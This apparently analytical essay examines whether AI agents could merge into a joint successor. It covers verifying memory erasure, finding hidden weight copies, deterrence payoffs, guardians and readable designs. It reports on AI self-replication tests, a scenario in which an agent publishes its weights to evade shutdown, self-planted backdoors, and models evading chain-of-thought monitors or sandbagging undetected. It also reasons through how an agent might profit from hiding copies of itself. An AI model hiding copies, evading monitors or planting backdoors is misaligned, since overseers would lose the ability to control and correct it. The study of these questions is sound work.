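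The method is also slow for a party with a million such drives, because A would have to send a million terabytes. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes a 2011 method by Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs in which the verifier sends only a short random value. The device uses this value to calculate numbers that fill its memory, and it is hard for the device to answer the verifier's questions without storing those numbers. Security proofs for methods of this kind assume an ideal fingerprint function, but no real function is quite ideal.

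A device could defeat either method by passing A's data to another computer, which would calculate the fingerprint while the device kept B's weights. Until 2019, software methods assumed that the device was completely isolated during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that complete isolation isn't necessary if the device can communicate with its helper only slowly. A signal can't travel more than 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if A demands each answer within a millisecond, a helper more than 150 kilometres away can't reply in time. A helper in the next room could, so A would still have to search the building.

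### Devices that nobody declared

A proof of erasure covers only the devices that B presents, so A also needs evidence that B has no others. Storage devices are easy to hide, since a one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.

People who design international agreements on AI have a similar problem, because a country could declare most of its AI chips and secretly use the rest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, would require countries to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into monitored buildings. To find undeclared clusters, inspectors would compare chip sales with declarations, study satellite images and electricity use, interview technicians and encourage whistleblowers.

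Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight such proposals. They concluded that countries could keep monitoring known chips and newly made ones even if an agreement had to cover ever smaller clusters, but that finding hidden clusters would become infeasible. The table combines their description of sites that nobody has tried to hide with the timetable in the MIRI draft:

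| Computing power, in H100 chips | Power use | What an observer outside could see | When the MIRI draft expects registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers beside a fairly small building | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those of a hospital or hotel | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Day 100 |
| 16 | About 16 kW | Nothing distinctive | Year 2 |
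| 1 | About 1 kW | Nothing distinctive | Never |

The claim that observers can usually find sites with 10,000 chips is based on a single study of satellite images. The program in that study recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Intelligence agencies may do better than the public research suggests.

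Monitoring the electricity grid can also miss surviving copies, because a capable AI could build its own power supply. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can generate.

Counting chips as they leave the factory looks more promising, because few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organisation Epoch AI that traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could reduce the number of untraced chips to about a million.

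Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) shows how uncertain such counts can be. It estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's total, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Public allegations account for almost 300,000. The estimate for the rest depends partly on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Epoch AI assumes about 25%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

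A party can use these figures to judge how much confidence to take from a search that finds nothing. Suppose A is 70% sure that B has kept no copy. If the search would find an existing copy 25% of the time, a clean result would raise A's confidence only to 76%. If it would find one 80% of the time, a clean result would raise A's confidence to 92%. A needs 80% confidence in the merger as a whole, and it has other doubts.

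A hidden copy is also harder to find than a forbidden training project. Inspectors under an arms-control agreement look for enough chips to train a powerful new system, but running a copy takes fewer. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them, which is below the MIRI draft's limit of 16, can hold a network with a trillion one-byte weights. A dormant copy on a drive needs no chips or electricity, and satellites could not find it.

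Monitoring network traffic could catch a copy as it leaves, and limiting traffic would slow the copying. If B's data centre can send out at most one gigabyte a day, a terabyte of weights would take about 1,000 days to send. But the limit doesn't affect copies B made before it came into force. It also fails if B can compress its weights heavily or have someone carry a drive out of the building.

Inspections need to be faster for AIs than for states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, gives a country 24 hours to open a suspected site and allows at most 20 such inspections a year. During those hours, inspectors could stop trucks from leaving with chips, but an AI could erase or send away a copy of itself in minutes. Parties to a merger could more readily adopt the draft's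 rule that broken and retired chips count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction. They could likewise assume that every drive that ever held an old agent's weights still holds them until inspectors have certified that the drive was destroyed.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, considers verification in data centres possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. It sees much worse prospects for verifying detailed rules on mobile devices, one of the places where a small copy could hide. But the merging parties would have some advantages over governments. Once B has handed over its land and buildings, the successor can search them without permission, and it can go on searching after A has shut down. A would have to trust the successor to do this, so the search is only as reliable as the checks on the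 successor.

### Whether a party knows its own copies

A can rely on B's list of its own copies only if B knows where they all are, which is hard even with today's systems. Arbel and colleagues point out that a single conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world, and that AI agents make many decisions that no person reviews. The list would be even less reliable if B's agents could copy themselves without B's knowledge.

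*RepliBench*, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether AI agents have the skills to copy themselves. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks. Models had trouble passing identity checks and keeping a copy running for long. The tests measured separate skills in controlled settings, and nobody observed a model escaping. The models are now well over a year old, and their successors are much more capable. An AI advanced enough to negotiate a merger would probably have all of these skills.

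If a model's weights have been published, nobody, including the developer, could show that every copy is gone, because anyone can download the weights and run them privately. If spies had stolen B's weights, B couldn't prove that no copies of it remained, even if it wanted to.

### Making a hidden copy a bad bet

If A can't rule out a hidden copy, it can still try to make keeping one not worth the risk. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, applies to AI agreements an idea from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who study "covert" adversaries that cheat only if they expect to escape detection. A sufficient chance of being caught and a sufficient penalty can deter such an adversary, even if security is imperfect.

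Let s be the chance that a copy succeeds, g what B gains if it does, c the chance that somebody discovers it, and l what B then loses. Keeping a copy pays if

s · g > c · l

Suppose a merger is worth 100 and gives A and B 50 each. If B hides a copy of itself, the copy has a 10% chance of raising B's share to 80, so B's expected gain is 0.1 × 30 = 3. The successor is programmed to stop building the gardens B values if it finds the copy, and B would then lose its 50. At a 6% chance of discovery, B's expected loss is 0.06 × 50 = 3, so the penalty deters B only if the chance of discovery is higher than 6%.

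That sounds achievable, even compared with the lowest detection rate that Epoch AI considers for smuggling. The successor also has a long time to search. Even a 0.1% chance of finding a copy each year adds up to a 9.5% chance over a century. If a copy acts quickly, the successor has less time to find it, but acting also makes the copy easier to notice.

The insurance motive changes the calculation. Suppose B thinks there is a 20% chance that the successor is unsound and will give it nothing, and that a copy could then recover 20 on average. The penalty has no force in that case, because B has nothing left to lose. The copy's expected value is

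0.8 × (3 − 50c) + 0.2 × 20 = 6.4 − 40c

B now keeps a copy unless the chance of discovery exceeds 16%. Better checks on the successor would therefore also reduce the incentive to keep copies.

The penalty could also fall on an honest party. If A has seen B's weights during the negotiations, A could plant a copy of B where the successor will find it and get the whole planet. A backup that B had forgotten would have the same effect. If there is a 2% chance of a false accusation, an honest party's expected share falls from 50 to 49. The parties could reduce this loss by allowing time to declare forgotten copies, and by requiring evidence of who made a copy before imposing the full penalty. But both measures also make it easier for a guilty party to escape.

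### A copy with nothing

A copy that controls no factories, money or weapons has much less chance of success. Arbel and colleagues similarly argue that AI agents need resources to accomplish their goals, which they call the resource constraint thesis. If a copy's chance of success falls from 10% to 0.1%, its expected gain falls from 3 to 0.03, and a 0.06% chance of discovery is enough to deter B from keeping it for attack. The parties can therefore look for hidden factories, weapons and large groups of chips, which is easier than proving that no copy exists because these are much harder to hide than a drive.

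An escaped copy of an old agent can acquire resources. In the AI Futures Project scenario, Agent-4 at first treats copying its weights as a last resort, because an escaped copy would have little computing power and no powerful allies. After the shutdown, it publishes its weights and offers its services to governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen countries begin to use it. The United States asks countries to let inspectors search their data centres for Agent-4's "fingerprint", a recognisable pattern in how the model behaves. The scenario's author doubts that such a test would work against an AI that tried to defeat it.

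After a merger, a surviving copy could find similar hosts only if independent countries, companies or other AIs remained. It could offer them its abilities and its knowledge of the successor in return for hosting it.

A surviving copy of an old agent needs few resources to trigger a backdoor in the successor. The parties therefore can't treat a copy with few resources as harmless unless they are confident that the successor has no backdoor.

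### Keeping the parents as guardians

The parties could avoid much of this by not shutting down. Each could hand its resources to the successor but leave one declared copy running where everyone can watch it, with the power to intervene if the successor goes wrong. These copies could notice if the successor's goal had drifted or its training had instilled the wrong one, and they could order a repair. B would also have less reason to hide a copy, because its declared copy would already protect it. A would still need to check that B's declared copy was the only one.

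It is hard to decide what the guardians should be allowed to do. Suppose either guardian can halt the successor, and a halt would leave A with 40 and B with 10. A's guardian can then threaten a halt unless the successor builds more telescopes, and B would do better to accept any share above 10 than to let the halt happen. The parties would again be bargaining based on what each would get without a deal, which the merger was meant to end. If both guardians have to agree before either acts, neither can make this threat. But if the successor then drifts towards gardens, B's guardian gains by refusing to agree to a correction.

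A narrower power would let either guardian return the successor to an earlier version that both parties had approved. A guardian could not use this power to replace the agreed goal with one it liked better. It could still threaten to wipe out years of learning, and if the approved version had a fault, going back to it would not fix the fault.

The parties could also limit how long the guardians last. A guardian that will shut down in ten years can catch early faults, such as an accidental bias that appears in the successor's first decisions. But it has a reason to use its remaining power just before the deadline, and the parties then face the same problem of confirming a shutdown.

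Any guardian would also have to keep up with the successor. If the parents stay as they were at the merger, the successor may learn to give them reassuring answers. If they go on learning, their own goals may drift, and they need computing power that they could use against each other. Dai argued for merging on the grounds that one check would be enough, but with guardians, each party has to keep watching the other party's guardian as well as the successor.

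## Whether the gains from merging would favour readable AI designs

Much of A's checking is hard because neural networks are opaque. It would be easier between AIs with readable designs, whose goals and reasoning an outsider can inspect and understand. If merging brings large gains, readable AIs should do better than their rivals, and competition might eventually leave few opaque ones.

### The argument from competition

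An agent that can prove what it will do can make agreements that others can't. Suppose everyone knows that A would win a war against B nine times out of ten, and that the war would cost each side a trillion dollars. Both would save money by rolling a ten-sided die instead and letting A take over B unless the die lands on ten. But if A lost the roll, it could attack anyway, which would raise B's risk of conquest from 90% to 99%. B would agree to the roll only if A could show that it would accept the result.

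The economist Robin Hanson had written that people could live comfortably beside far more capable robots if the robots kept peace with people under the same laws they used among themselves. Dai replied in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves. A participant in the discussion that followed compared people to a Native American tribe that relied on the rules European powers kept with one another.

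Dai also concluded that anyone who wants an AI to be both safe and competitive must preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs. The selection argument extends this conclusion to readability. When a critic objected that an AI's goals might be impossible to separate from the rest of its network, Dai replied that another AI, nearly as intelligent, would probably have separable goals, and would win because it could merge. Designers can also search a much wider range of minds than biological evolution could, and would have reason to look for ones that coordinate well.

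An opaque AI might rebuild itself before it lost out on the gains from merging. *Proof of Collusion* suggests that AIs would do this to make themselves trustworthy to others, but notes that an AI could plant a backdoor in itself as it did so. To prevent this, it proposes that the other AI retrain the rebuilt one without seeing its details, using encryption that allows calculation on hidden data. The post offers this as a rough idea, and the retrained AI would have to trust the other AI not to plant a backdoor.

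### AIs that people can correct

Corrigible AIs let people shut down or change them and any successors they build. Dai also warned in his 2019 post that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that was not corrigible, or was corrigible in a different way.

Suppose A is corrigible and B is not. If the successor obeys A's owners, they can order it to abandon B's goals once B has shut down, so B will refuse to merge. If the successor doesn't obey them, A has handed everything to a system its owners can't control, which a corrigible AI is not supposed to do. Two corrigible AIs with different owners have a similar problem, because they have to decide whose orders the successor will obey.

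The owners could solve some of this by agreeing that the successor will accept a change only if both groups approve it, though neither group could then correct a fault alone. A corrigible AI could also join a looser arrangement, as Elara-3 does in the AI Futures Project scenario, where the rivals build a common enforcer and none of them has to shut down. So Dai's warning applies mainly to full mergers. But if full mergers are much more profitable than looser deals, competition will favour AIs that people can't correct, even if other AIs can read them easily.

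### Opaque parties with a readable successor

The parties don't have to be readable themselves if they can build a readable successor. A then needs to understand the machine that will receive its resources, but not B's network. The supporter of the sealed arena similarly argued that even people could negotiate there, although nobody can read a human mind, because each side sends a program to bargain for it. Competition would then favour agents that are good at building readable machines, whether or not the agents themselves are readable.

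Jointly building a readable successor would spare each party the risk of showing its weights to a rival, but it would not reveal whether either had stated its goals truthfully or kept a hidden copy of itself. The successor would have to be readable instead of the parties, which may make it less capable than an opaque one.

Suppose again that a sound merger is worth 100, split equally, and that each party expects 40 without a merger and nothing from a betrayal. Each party then has to be 80% sure that the successor is sound to break even. If a readable successor achieves 10% less, each share falls to 45 and the break-even point rises to 89%. Readability is still worthwhile if it raises a party's confidence from 77% to 95%, because the expected payoff from merging rises from 38.5 to about 42.8, which is more than the 40 it expects without a merger. If the readable successor achieves 20% less,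 each share is 40 and the parties gain nothing from merging, however sure they are.

### When readability pays

Readability is more of a gamble for an AI that has to adopt it before it knows whom it will meet. Suppose that being readable costs an agent 10, through lost capability, and that a merger is worth 25 to each party but is possible only if both are readable. Measured against what each would get as an opaque agent without a merger, the payoffs are:

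| | B is readable | B is opaque |
|---|---|---|
| **A is readable** | A gets 15, B gets 15 | A gets −10, B gets 0 |
| **A is opaque** | A gets 0, B gets −10 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If q is the probability that the other agent is readable, a readable agent expects a payoff of 25q − 10, which is positive only if q is above 0.4. The situation is stable when both agents are readable or both are opaque. If both are readable, an agent that turns opaque drops from 15 to 0. If both are opaque, an agent that becomes readable alone loses 10, although both would gain by becoming readable together.

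In a large population where agents meet at random, readable designs would spread only once they made up more than 40% of it. A readable agent loses 2.5 on average when the share is 30%, so readable designs die out, but it gains 2.5 when the share is 50%. The selection argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of how readable agents would get past 40%.

Opacity also has advantages, which raise the threshold for q. A rival that can read A's code may learn the lowest offer A would accept. If hiding this earns an opaque agent 5 in its other dealings, readability is worthwhile only if q is above 0.6. If becoming readable reduces an agent's payoff by only 5 and opacity has no such advantage, the threshold falls to 0.2.

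Readable agents could get past the threshold by seeking each other out, since they can recognise each other. Suppose only 10% of agents are readable, but a readable agent finds a readable partner half the time by searching and otherwise meets someone at random. Its chance of a readable partner is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 55%, and it gains 3.75 on average. Two opaque agents could also agree to merge first and then rebuild themselves while watching each other, so that neither gave up 10 without getting the merger. This works only if rebuilding is quick. A developer that has to choose a design before training starts can't wait to see what others do.

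One sceptic in the discussion of Dai's post compared AIs to animals, which would all save energy by cooperating but also evolve ways to take the benefits without cooperating themselves. This kind of cheating doesn't arise in the game above, because an opaque agent gets nothing from a readable one. It would become possible if an opaque agent could pass off a readable decoy as itself, because it would then get the gains of a merger without losing the 10 that readable agents give up.

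### What readable networks cost today

The invented cost of 10 matters a great deal, and research on networks built to be readable suggests that the real cost is high. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step they kept only the largest weights, gradually reducing the number until about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each unit connects to only a few others, so a person can follow what it does.

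The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. One unit detected the opening mark, another distinguished single marks from double ones, and a later part of the network copied that information to the end. The circuit worked almost perfectly with the rest of the network frozen. When the researchers disabled the circuits and left everything else running, the models did much worse.

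Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a failure. One model estimated how deeply lists were nested by averaging over the text it had read, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause errors. It did, and very long lists also caused errors in ordinary networks of similar ability. A party to a merger would value this kind of prediction highly, because ordinary tests might never have included such a list.

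But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely to match the most capable systems. Larger sparse models were both more capable and more readable, but nobody has yet kept them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people can explain many of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary networks. A later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists scale and computing cost as obstacles.

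Two equal parties that merge can at most double their computing power, which wouldn't make up for a hundredfold penalty while other rivals remained. Slowness would matter less for a successor that had absorbed every rival. The parties might also need only part of the successor to be readable. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's representation of the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary network, the ordinary network's answer shifted accordingly. They suggest using this method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception. Two parties could try it on how the successor chooses between telescopes and gardens, though the results so far are preliminary.

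### Reasoning written in words

Today's most capable models already have a form of readability that is easier to achieve. Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on hard problems it writes intermediate results in a chain of thought and reads them back.

In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by some forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, urged developers to protect people's ability to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. It gives two reasons why this monitoring is possible. In a transformer, a long enough series of reasoning steps has to pass through the written text, because nothing else carries results from later layers back to earlier ones. Models also tend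 to write out their reasoning when they don't need to, and misbehaving models have written such things as "Let's sabotage".

The researchers called this opportunity fragile. Heavier training on outcomes alone could make models' written reasoning drift away from plain English, and training models to make that reasoning look good could teach them to hide what they are doing. New architectures might let models reason without writing. The researchers wanted developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

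Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability. Its *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes completed sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI's more detailed safety report calls the drop in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

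The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. It measured monitorability indirectly, by testing how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better initial training and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase control over writing.

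Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its final output. This improved monitorability in all three models that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. The experiments did not involve a model trying to deceive a rival.

Even a well-preserved chain of thought would be weak evidence in a merger. It shows how a model reached one decision, and a model that can control its text can write what the other party hopes to read. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a British test in which an AI monitor missed more of another AI's violations when it saw the full reasoning and the record of actions than when it saw the record alone.

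### Why developers made these choices

Developers have so far treated readability as a means of human oversight. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 appeal, writes that monitoring the chain of thought has been the company's main way of checking how its models behave in new situations. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) also explains that OpenAI hid this text from users, and therefore from rivals, when it released its first reasoning model. It did so mainly to avoid pressure to make the text look good, and secondarily to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the text.

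Computing costs favoured less readable designs. Astra uses a "looped" design for part of its network, which passes data through the same block of layers several times without writing anything down in between. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model ...* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such networks can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing. Hidden reasoning is also harder for competitors to copy. Pachocki said that OpenAI had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible, and that any growing difficulty in monitoring would come from other causes. The OpenAI study in November, however, found that some changes in architecture contribute to that difficulty. Inc. Russia reports that a smaller model reasoning at length, a more readable alternative, can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, though the smaller model needs more computing.

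Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. In the game above, an agent prefers to be readable if the others are. The companies may be in a worse position, because a company that saves money by making its models opaque gains even if all its competitors' models stay readable, so it has a reason to break a standard that nobody enforces.

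Pachocki lists dealing with other AIs among the causes of the decline, because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised. In this case, cooperation between AIs helped make them less readable to people, the reverse of what the selection argument predicts.

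The closest any company came to openness for the sake of a deal was in November, when OpenAI published internal figures on how well its models predict text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* acknowledges that this gives competitors a clearer picture of its progress, but says the need for shared safety measures outweighs that concern. The figures describe the models' general ability, not their goals.

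None of this evidence tests the selection argument directly. People still choose the designs, and no AI has yet lost a chance to merge because others couldn't read it. The evidence mostly concerns the drawbacks of readability, which are large for sparse networks and, for written reasoning, large enough to influence commercial decisions.

### Doubts about explicit goals and early mergers

Some of Dai's critics argue that an AI might behave as if it maximized a utility function without having an explicit one, in which case there may be nothing simple to make readable. Dai answers that a nearly as intelligent AI with separable goals would outcompete it, but nobody knows yet whether such AIs are possible. Sparse networks are an attempt at something similar, but so far they are much less capable than ordinary networks that use the same amount of computing.

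Critics also doubt that machines would coordinate more easily than people. A program that breaks an agreement can copy itself elsewhere to escape punishment, which is harder for people because they have bodies. AIs may also differ from each other more than people do and find each other harder to predict. Readable designs would help AIs predict each other, but would do little to prevent escape unless they also revealed where the copies were.

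Another sceptic accepts that AIs will coordinate better in time but expects the ability to grow gradually. Current AIs can't merge, and this sceptic thinks people will hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than people. People would then see power concentrating and could respond, and AIs with different goals would lose less by working within the law than by going to war. The reply is that gradual progress can still end with many AIs acting as one. Gradual progress would also give readable designs more time to pass the threshold in the game, because the first mergers could be small and partial.

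A commenter on *Proof of Collusion* argues that proving things about neural networks is extremely hard, and that a method that worked on large ones would also make AI safety much easier. By the time AIs can verify one another, people may already have used the same tools to verify them. That depends on whether people could understand the results. In *AI 2027*, the humans who read Agent-5's code could not understand it.
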